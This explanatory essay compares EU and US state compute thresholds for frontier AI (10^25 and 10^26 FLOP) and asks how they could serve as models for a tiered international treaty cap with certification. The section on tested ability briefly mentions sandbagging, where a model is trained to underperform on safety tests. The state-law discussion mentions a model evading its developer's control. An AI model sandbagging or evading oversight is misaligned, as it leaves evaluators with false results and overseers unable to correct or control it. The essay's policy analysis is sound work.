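# Domestic AI thresholds as models for tiered international caps

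## What domestic thresholds do, and what a tiered treaty would ask of them

A tiered international cap on artificial intelligence is a proposed treaty. States would agree to forbid AI models above a set level, and would open higher levels, one at a time, only after an authorised body had certified that the conditions for safety were met. No such treaty exists, but a small body of domestic law already sorts AI models by level and treats the upper ones differently: the European Union's AI Act, and statutes in California, New York and Illinois. The companies that build the largest models have also written policies with levels in them. A treaty drafter would naturally borrow from all of these. But legislators wrote most of these rules to make developers examine their models and report on them, while the treaty would stop developers from building models above the cap.

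### Why lawmakers count computation

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. In training, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. *Training compute* is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition, on decimal numbers. A rule of thumb for ordinary language models is six FLOP for each weight, for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26. The smaller model is just under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while the larger one exceeds both that and the American state thresholds of 10^26.

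Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers mostly because developers can tell before training that they are likely to cross one. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26. A hundred thousand such chips would need about twelve days at full speed, which real clusters do not sustain. Assembling that much hardware takes deliberate planning. The preamble to the AI Act, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, supports an early notification duty on the same grounds, noting that training a general-purpose model takes planning, including setting compute aside in advance.

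*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested after vetoing an earlier AI bill, compares possible measures of danger by when each becomes known. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, since it has to budget for it. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and effects on the public only after release. There are also fairly authoritative methods for counting compute, and data centre operators may be able to check a developer's figure.

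Lawmakers use compute because more of it has generally meant a more capable model, but it does not measure risk directly. Better algorithms let later developers reach the same ability with less compute, and compute does not reflect how many people use the model. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute thresholds should not stand alone and may work best as a first filter, an easy way to find the developers who deserve a closer look.

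### The vocabulary of a tiered rule

Bommasani and colleagues define a *threshold* as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. In one of their examples, US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face heightened supervision from the Federal Reserve. A *tier* is the band between two thresholds. European law has one that runs from 10^23 FLOP, above which the European Commission treats a model that generates language as general-purpose, to 10^25 FLOP, where heavier duties begin. A *trigger* is the event that moves someone into a tier. For example, an online platform comes under the stricter part of the Digital Services Act when it reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU.

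A *rebuttable presumption* is a legal conclusion that applies automatically unless the affected party disproves it. For example, many legal systems presume that a person missing for long enough is dead, and the missing person can rebut this by proving they are alive.

A *cap* is a ban above a threshold, which for AI means a ban on developing or deploying the model. US law caps lead at 100 parts per million in the parts of children's products that a child can reach, and reporting a higher level does not exempt a toymaker from the limit. *Certification* is a finding by an authorised body that a model or developer meets the conditions for a higher tier. A Clean Air Act permit is similar, and a chemical plant needs one if it could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year.

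### The domestic instruments

The European threshold is the lowest. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and so classifies it as having *systemic risk*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* explains that this term covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and can spread widely through the economy and society. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four further duties for providers of these models: testing the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and ensuring cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the provider argue that its model is an exception.

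In the United States, the states have moved first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets two tiers. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, is a "frontier developer" with light duties. A frontier developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large" frontier developer with heavier duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two thresholds. Amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 aligned New York's law with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois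 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues highlight in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Developers' own frameworks measure what a model can do, such as whether it gives real help in making a biological weapon. These frameworks began as voluntary documents. The state laws now require large developers to publish one, to define in it the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, and to comply with it. The laws specify which developers must do this but let each company choose its own thresholds.

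| Instrument | What is measured | Where the line sits | What follows from passing it | Who decides | Can the decision be contested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute; other criteria if the Commission designates a model | 10^25 FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Provider notifies; Commission rules | Yes, by argument to the Commission |
| California | Training compute, then company revenue | 10^26 FLOP; $500 million a year | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a published framework and risk summaries | Developer, at the risk of a suit by the Attorney General | Only in court |
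| New York | Same | Same | Much as California, plus a filed disclosure statement | Developer; a state office collects filings; the Attorney General can sue | Hearing before a filing penalty; otherwise in court |
| Illinois | Same | Same | Much as New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Developer; a state agency collects filings; the Attorney General can sue | Hearing before a filing penalty; otherwise in court |
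| Developers' frameworks | Dangerous abilities, found by testing | Wherever the developer puts it | The safeguards the developer has promised | Developer | No outside decision to contest; the three states can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework |

A developer may still build and sell a model that crosses any of the compute thresholds. Some governments can stop a model, but those powers come from other rules and mostly do not depend on a numerical threshold.

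### A line that forbids

A tiered treaty would reverse the default. States would agree on a level above which nobody may develop or deploy a model, and each tier above that level would stay prohibited until certification. Domestic law would still apply below it, perhaps with a middle band in which developers need a licence.

Treaty drafters would have to decide early whether a certificate covers a single model or opens the tier to everyone. If it covers a single model, the next developer would have to apply separately. If it opens the tier to everyone, one successful application would raise the cap for the whole world, so a great deal would depend on one set of tests.

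Two of the state laws already contain a sentence roughly like this. In New York and Illinois, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. To meet that condition, the company submits its names, addresses, owners and contacts and pays a share of the regulator's costs. The statement doesn't cover whether the model is safe. A New York developer who fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A treaty drafter could keep the sentence and require a safety certificate instead of the disclosure statement, but that change would involve nearly all the difficulty.

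Legislators knowingly chose the lighter approach. A California State Assembly analysis called the California bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than the one the governor had vetoed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends that choice on the grounds that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. By that reasoning, a cap looks like the worst kind of rule, because it depends entirely on a limit fixed in advance.

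The reply is that transparency works by letting people learn from failures. The state laws define catastrophic risk to include a single incident in which a model evades its developer's control and contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. California allows 15 days to report most critical incidents. Someone who expects the first such failure to be survivable can accept that, but someone who thinks it might not be will want the model certified first. This disagreement underlies the choice between duties and caps, and drafting thresholds more carefully will not resolve it.

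The choice does change how serious a misclassification is. If a harmless model lands above California's threshold, a small developer's main burden is to publish a web page with seven items, such as the release date and the languages the model handles, and to report any critical incidents. If a dangerous model lands below the threshold, the public loses some information. The California Legislature accepted this openly, finding that smaller or less advanced models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Under a cap, misclassifying a harmless model keeps a useful product off the market everywhere until someone certifies it. Missing a dangerous model allows what the treaty was meant to prevent, and correcting the classification later does not bring back copies of the weights already in circulation.

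A cap also gives developers a stronger incentive to hide models than a disclosure law does. Let G be what a developer gains by hiding a model, p the chance of detection and F the penalty. Looking only at money, hiding is profitable when G is larger than p × F. Under a disclosure law, G is small because hiding saves the developer only the cost of some reports and the embarrassment of what is in them. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. With an even chance of detection, the expected penalty is $500,000, which may be enough to deter developers from avoiding paperwork. Under a cap, G is the whole value of the forbidden model. If that is $10 billion, the penalty at the same odds has to exceed $20 billion to make hiding unprofitable. G also grows as others comply, because a developer that cheats alone has no rivals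 at that level.

One could fairly object that certification turns the cap back into a filter, since experts examine models above the compute threshold and let the harmless ones through, much as Bommasani and colleagues recommend. But the state laws allow a developer to sell the model during the examination, while the treaty makes the developer wait, possibly for years if nobody can yet say what a convincing safety test looks like, and bear the cost of the delay.

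### The five jobs of a tiered rule

Any tiered rule needs a quantity to measure, a threshold, a way to detect who has crossed it, a process for contesting the result, and a way to update the threshold as the technology changes. Domestic law has some way of handling each of these tasks, but a ban makes each task harder in a different way.

A threshold first has to measure something, which can be a property of the developer (its revenue), the training run (compute), the model (test results) or the model's impact (number of users). A disclosure law can mix these freely, but a treaty that forbids *development* has to bind before the model exists, so it can't rely on the model's test results or user numbers. Even a drafter who cares only about dangerous abilities is therefore pushed towards compute for the outermost threshold.

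Setting the threshold is harder than it looks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, which suggests that separate legislatures can converge without a treaty. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork" in the same statutes. Both descriptions are partly right, because the states use the same thresholds but attach different requirements to them. The American states' thresholds and the EU's differ by a factor of ten. A developer can handle that difference by obeying both sets of rules, but countries that promise each other not to cross a threshold need to use the same one.

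Detecting a breach depends heavily on the developer's honesty. Under the state laws, each company determines for itself whether the definitions cover it. Bommasani and colleagues warn that this arrangement can lead to "widespread null compliance", citing New York's experience with an earlier AI rule. Treaties add a harder case, in which the developer is a government.

The EU has a written procedure for contesting a classification, in which the provider carries the burden of proof. The state laws have no equivalent, so a developer cannot escape the 10^26 definition by showing that its model is harmless. This hardly matters when the consequence is having to file a report, but it would matter a great deal to a company or country barred from using a finished model.

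Domestic thresholds could mislead most as models for *revising* the line. The European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and has put the present figure under review. California's Department of Technology will advise the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether the state's definitions still fit. But these laws are largely meant to follow the leading models. The European Commission defines systemic risk in terms of the most advanced models "at any given point in time", and California's reviewers must keep the definition focused on models at the frontier. A line with that purpose tends to move up as ordinary models grow. An international cap is meant to keep a fixed degree of danger out of reach, so its line would have to move down as better algorithms deliver the same ability with less compute.

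## Choosing what to measure: compute, ability or company size

Section 22757.14(b) of California's Business and Professions Code lists what the California Department of Technology must consider in its yearly review of the frontier definitions. Developers should be able to tell as early as possible, preferably before they train or deploy a model, whether a definition covers them. The determination should be simple, and someone other than the developer should be able to verify it. The department must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, so California could eventually adopt the measure used in a treaty.

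These criteria closely match those in the scoping chapter of the California Report. Bommasani and colleagues called them determination time, measurability and external verifiability, but started instead from the principle that the measure should fit the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to protect startups can use headcount or revenue. One worried about misuse of a particular ability should test for that ability, and one worried about large-scale disruption should look at how widely people use the model.

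Purpose matters because a measure can satisfy all the practical criteria and still have nothing to do with danger. In *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, a response to a draft of the California Report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) propose four more criteria: how closely a measure tracks risk, how well it resists evasion, how clear it is to the people it binds, and how easily it adapts. The first two matter most for a cap because developers have more reason to evade it.

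### What each measure catches and misses

Developers would find it hard to avoid a training compute threshold just by using less compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer with a given set of algorithms can't cut compute without making the model less capable. Training costs also rise with compute. At the paper's 2024 prices, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts most startups and universities without referring to company size.

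Compute is less closely linked to danger. More compute lowers a model's *loss*, which is its error in predicting text. Lower loss usually brings more ability, and more ability usually brings more risk. Each of these steps has exceptions, which is why Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

One important exception is o1-mini, a much smaller version of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. OpenAI released both in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, judge that o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, yet it beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. Developers can also use *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*,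 warns that a developer could distil a frontier model into one that California's definition misses, and suggests counting the teacher's compute as well. A cap would narrow this gap a little, because nobody could lawfully train a teacher above the cap. The gap would remain if such a teacher was already on the market when the treaty began, and would reopen once one was certified.

Compute thresholds also catch the wrong models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) notes that a model needs extra compute for each language it serves, so a single threshold penalises multilingual models. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion weights, performed worse than Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. Setting separate thresholds for different fields creates loopholes. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations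 for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Hooker observes that a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total.

One attempted fix is *effective compute*, which adjusts the raw figure for better algorithms. If new methods get the same performance from a quarter of the operations, a run of 10^25 operations counts as 4 × 10^25. In principle, a treaty could use this measure to hold a cap at a constant level of ability. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against it. They found no agreement on which kind of performance to use as the yardstick, and outsiders would need to see a company's algorithmic secrets to check the result.

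**Tested ability** comes closer to what people fear, but tests need at least a partly trained model. Small changes in wording can change a model's answers, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove its absence. A developer can also choose convenient tests or train the model to do badly on them, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look. A certification rule partly fixes this, because a developer who hasn't looked has nothing to show the certifier, but developers are still tempted to produce a clean result.

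The sources disagree about whether outsiders can check ability more easily than compute. Bommasani and colleagues think outsiders may be able to rerun risk tests, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's hardware. Heim and Koessler think compute is easier to check, because a data centre operator can confirm usage without seeing the model's design or training data. Ability is easier to check once a model is on sale, because anyone can test it, but a ban on development has to work on models that nobody outside the laboratory has seen.

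The number of users can stay unclear even after release, because the developer of an openly downloadable model may not know who runs it. The EU includes the number of users among its supplementary criteria, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has 10,000 registered business users there. Counting users makes sense for harms that grow with popularity, but it would catch a popular, harmless writing assistant and miss a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, such as the one Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine trading on financial markets for its developer.

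Company revenue is a simple measure, and outsiders can often check the accounts it comes from, but it is a poor indicator of danger. A California State Assembly committee added a revenue test to the state's bill, initially at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups rather than to measure danger. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against generic measures of company size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small organisation with an influential model. Such measures can also catch large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Curl gives an example of each error. Airbnb has ample revenue and uses Qwen, a model that anyone can download from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, and the law counted the compute Alibaba had used to train it, Airbnb might be classed as a large frontier developer. If the law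 ignored that compute, firms such as Cursor and Harvey could build near-frontier products on the same kind of base without being classed that way. Alibaba hasn't disclosed Qwen's training compute, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could easily determine whether Airbnb had crossed the threshold.

Requiring a model to exceed two thresholds, rather than either one, catches fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones. Suppose each of two measures misses one in ten dangerous models and wrongly catches one in ten harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A rule that applies only when a model exceeds both thresholds misses 19 percent of dangerous models and catches 1 percent of harmless ones. A rule that applies when it exceeds either threshold misses 1 percent of dangerous models and catches 19 percent of harmless ones. The American states require both high compute and high revenue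 for their heavier duties, which suits legislators who mainly fear burdening small firms. A treaty drafter who mainly fears missing a dangerous model should be wary of requiring both.

The two California lists share the first three criteria in this table, and the last two come from Arnold and Bernardo.

| Measure | Early determination | Simplicity | Outside verification | Tracks danger | Resists evasion |
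|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Good: developers budget for it | Fair: disputes over what to count | Fair: through data centres | Fair, and weakening | Fair: distillation, extra compute in use |
| Effective compute | Poor: needs performance results | Poor: no agreed yardstick | Poor: exposes secrets | Fair to good, depending on yardstick | Fair to poor |
| Tested ability | Poor: needs a model | Poor: results vary with method | Good with access, otherwise poor | Good, but tests miss things | Poor: sandbagging, selective testing |
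| Company revenue | Good: last year's accounts | Good | Good for most companies | Poor | Fair: regulators can group affiliates |
| AI research spending | Good if plans count | Fair: must define AI research | Fair: through accounts | Fair | Fair: same remedy |
| Number of users | Poor: after release | Fair; poor for downloadable models | Fair | Fair for widespread harm, poor for misuse | Poor: internal use escapes |
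| Compute and revenue together | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair: misses small developers | Fair to poor: two ways out |
| Compute, then ability tests | Good for the first stage | Poor for the second | Depends on access at the second | Good | Fair |

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company, not the model, the trigger for regulation. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Because plans count, a developer would know its status before training anything. The test also avoids part of Bommasani and colleagues' complaint about generic company measures, since it would exclude an airline with enormous revenue and a small AI team.

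Part of the argument is that nobody can say reliably where one model ends and the next begins. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and wrap them in other software. A duty to report on each new model needs a legal definition of "new", and a poor definition will either require paperwork for trivial changes or fail to cover large ones. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any major abilities it has found in the systems it is training, storing or using.

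Other dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer owns a powerful agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it, and the serious risk comes from using them together. Ball's earlier *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise proposed covering all of a firm's models, including internal ones, along with its research and business practices.

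There is plenty of precedent for regulating companies. American law regulates banks largely as institutions, partly because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators approve individual products, and what a manufacturer does after making a pill rarely makes that pill more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking. They also expect a company threshold to need revising less often, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology.

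A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already have ways of treating commonly controlled firms as one, and that such a split would be easy to notice with perhaps five to ten frontier developers in the United States. They concede that regulating the largest companies may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for smaller developers. Strict limits on possessing powerful models might then be necessary, but they doubt these would work without intensive international coordination. A tiered treaty would try to supply that coordination, so their argument does not resolve the treaty drafter's main problem.

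*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points to the same weakness. It accepts company regulation as a foundation but not as a complete solution, because such regulation works poorly for downloadable models and decentralised development. Licensing could also protect incumbents, and compliance could become a formality. Arnold and Bernardo have a more basic objection, that the special problems of advanced models come from the models themselves, and that the developers of those models vary considerably.

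Ball and Ramakrishnan described a hybrid in which training one large model brings a company into scope and the duties then cover its wider conduct. They thought this could be a sensible intermediate step. California's law, enacted later the same year, is broadly of this kind. The US federal government may take the idea further. In 2026, Lawfare described a proposal for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer, and reported that the executive branch was actively considering one.

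Only some of this applies to an international cap. Company size can help decide who needs a licence or regular inspections, but the cap itself has to forbid an act. Unless the treaty is meant to ban large research budgets outright, the cap has to describe a training run or a model, because spending $1 billion on AI research is not the act that causes concern.

### Compute first, ability tests second

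In 2024, Heim and Koessler made the standard case for combining compute with testing. Compute would identify the models that deserve attention, and the developer would then have to notify the regulator, test the model and take some precautions. The test results would determine which safeguards the model needed in the longer run. They reason that a crude measure should trigger less burdensome and less definitive requirements, while more burdensome and definitive ones should rest on a better measure. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto of California's earlier bill, similarly defended compute as a way to focus on the few models most likely to develop dangerous abilities first.

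A compute cap fits this reasoning badly, since a ban is one of the most burdensome consequences a threshold can trigger. But Heim and Koessler accept heavier requirements when a threshold is high enough to affect only a few well-resourced actors, and they accept precautions that a developer can drop once tests show them to be unnecessary. A high cap with a working certification process could meet both conditions. If no developer can ever pass, however, the precaution becomes permanent and the ban rests on compute alone, which is a crude measure.

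Certification is also an "and" rule, because the ban applies only to a model that exceeds the compute threshold and fails to earn a certificate. With the error rates used above, 10 percent of dangerous models stay below the threshold and the tests wrongly clear a tenth of the rest, so 19 percent escape the ban. Demanding stronger evidence of safety would reduce the number of dangerous models wrongly cleared, but it would also keep more harmless models off the market and would not affect the dangerous models below the threshold.

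Hooker argued against compute thresholds in 2024 mainly because researchers have a poor record of using compute to forecast particular abilities, though they can forecast a model's loss fairly well. Their forecasts are often based on fewer than 100 models. Performance at writing code has risen predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have developed erratically. Hooker concluded that there was little scientific support for using an exact amount of compute to separate levels of risk.

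She proposed a relative threshold instead. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60 percent of the median. A relative threshold is a reasonable way to allocate a fixed number of auditors, but it would make a strange cap, because it would always ban the top-ranked models and allow the rest, even if all of them were harmless or all were dangerous.

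Both positions predate o1, and later evidence has favored Hooker on the importance of compute spent after the main training run. Heim and Koessler expected improvements after that run to be gradual, and recommended leaving them out of the count because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the compute. By mid-2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan were citing industry estimates of 10 to 20 percent for such later training. Hooker had also warned that compute spent while a model is in use could greatly raise its abilities. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra compute at this stage might make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. If the threshold included that compute, a model's legal status would depend on how people used it.

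This effect has limits. According to the same paper, a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the usual compute per answer. Arnold and Bernardo add that when two models use the same amount of compute to run, the one with more training still tends to do better. Training compute therefore remains a decent way to rank models built with similar methods. But it has become a worse guide to what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do, which people setting a cap need to know.

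Technical criticism of the thresholds continued in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes three ways around them: distillation, fine-tuning that takes little compute, and using more compute when running a model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* also lists the tools a model can use after release, such as web search. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August) calls on Congress to commission a definition of frontier AI based on abilities, with a process for updating it regularly.

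Legislators have mostly stayed with compute. The Center for Data Innovation reports that a bipartisan draft in the US House uses the same compute threshold as the three states, and that New York's March 2026 amendments removed language that had covered distilled models. A compute threshold is crude, but developers can compare their plans with a published number, and the alternative in practice may be worse. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the federal government has regularly prevented the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

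### When the developer is a state

Most of these measures rely on things that a government programme may not have. A military laboratory has a budget but no revenue. That budget may be secret or spread across several ministries, and a billion dollars buys different amounts of engineering in different countries. State-owned chips and electricity may not appear in the budget at market prices. The programme's users may be a few hundred officials. A domestic regulator can demand a company's accounts, but a treaty partner can't count on seeing those of a rival's defence ministry.

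Ability tests need even more cooperation, because the rival has to let someone run its model. Heim and Koessler worried that just publishing a company's test results could reveal its algorithmic progress and intensify competition. A government would similarly worry about revealing military secrets, and might give inspectors a weakened version of the model.

Compute looks better by comparison, because outsiders can in principle check it without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler suggest this could support verifiable commitments between states. But for domestic checks they rely on a cloud company to confirm what the developer did, and in a government programme the same body may own the data centre and develop the model. Treaty partners would then have to examine the chips and buildings themselves.

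Inspectors should find it easier to get access to a model for certification than for catching cheats, because a state that wants permission to enter a higher tier has a reason to cooperate, while one hiding a forbidden model has a strong reason to refuse. This favours using compute to set the cap and ability tests to grant the certificate, the same order that Heim and Koessler recommend for domestic law. The applicant must still trust inspectors who could learn from what they see, some of whom may work for its rivals.

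## Setting the number and counting towards it

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Officials chose both numbers, each a power of ten, with the models of 2023 in mind rather than from a measurement of danger. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December of that year, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute used by AI models, puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. On its list, only four public models had reached the EU threshold by then: GPT-4, its successor GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 from the startup Inflection, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google had announced that week. The threshold was therefore just below the compute of the best models of the day, which suited a law aimed at the most advanced ones.

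The US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, a threshold higher than any known model had reached. The same order set a lower threshold for biological models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research group GovAI, notes that a later US export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, also used 10^26 to define "controlled models". Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was among those who recommended the figure, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The first model known to exceed it was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). When California enacted its law that September, the threshold covered Grok-3, its successor Grok 4 and perhaps one or two others.

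Epoch AI's latest count has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It lists another 22 that are probably below that threshold but might reach it. The list stops at mid-2025, so the number today must be higher. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch AI marks as speculative. Several others have no estimate. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

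Forecasters expected the number of models above each threshold to grow quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for the later date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028.

These counts are less certain than they look, because most developers keep their compute secret. Where Epoch AI lacks technical details, it estimates compute from a model's test scores. For models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10^25. If that is too high by the same factor, the actual figure is about 7 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold.

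### Estimating a model's compute

A developer can do much better, because it knows the two numbers that matter most. Researchers usually write the rule of six FLOP per weight per token as

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting the work each weight does for each token. When the model makes a prediction, it multiplies by the weight and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to improve the weights then takes about four more.

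Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the weights by the tokens and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of California's. To reach 10^26 with the same model, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

The formula assumes that a model uses every weight for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for those N is the number of active weights. A model with a trillion weights that uses an eighth of them per token takes about as much compute to train as a 125-billion-weight model that uses them all.

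The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let a provider estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At half of peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The hardware method matters more to a treaty because an inspector who can't see a model's design may still be able to count chips and days.

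However, chips run faster when they handle numbers in a less precise format, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever the precision. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov says that moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers usually doubles the speed, but makes Nvidia's newest Rubin chips 4.4 times faster. An inspector who knows the chips and the days but not the number format could misjudge the number of operations by the same factor.

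The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 may have used 1.04 × 10^25, and any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could belong on either side of the 10^25 threshold. This hardly matters if the worst result of a mistake is a late notification. A treaty that bans everything above the threshold would have to say who bears the uncertainty. A cautious treaty would require the top of the margin to stay under the cap, so under a cap of 10^25 nobody could plan a run larger than about 7.7 × 10^24.

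### What goes into the total

The formula covers one training run, but developers do a lot of computing before and after it. The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. California's one-sentence rule counts the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

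| Computation | European Commission | California |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher of a distilled model | Left out | Not mentioned |
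| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Testing the finished model | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Answering users after release | Left out | Not mentioned |

*Synthetic data* is training material that a model has written, and the rule about discarded data can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the main training run of a model with 100 billion weights took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If its developer has it write 10 trillion tokens of worked solutions and trains it on the best trillion, both steps add to the total. Writing takes only the prediction step, at two operations per weight per token, so the 10 trillion tokens take 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the trillion kept takes another 6 × 10^23. The total is 1.16 × 10^25, above the European threshold of 10^25. If the Commission counted only the tokens that the developer kept, the total would be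 9.8 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

The developer could also stay below the threshold by publishing the synthetic data. The European Commission leaves public synthetic data out of the count because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. Few companies would give away valuable data to avoid some paperwork, but doing so might be worthwhile to stay under a cap.

Regulators would like to know how much of a teacher model's ability passes to its student in distillation, but neither counting the teacher's training compute nor leaving it out measures this. The Commission leaves it out, so a student that learned from a 2 × 10^26 FLOP teacher might count as a 5 × 10^24 FLOP model. Curl admits that including it would blur the line between models and be hard to trace. Counting the teacher's compute would also classify a tiny phone model as a frontier model if it had learned from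 one, however little it could do.

Compute spent in use is even harder to add to the total. Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10^11 operations to write each token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^15, less than a billionth of the training compute. Counting a single answer would therefore barely change the total, even if long reasoning made that answer far better. Counting all answers would change it a great deal, since the public's use of the model would match its training compute after about 47 trillion tokens, but the added compute would reflect how popular the model is. A treaty meant to control compute spent in use would need a separate limit on it.

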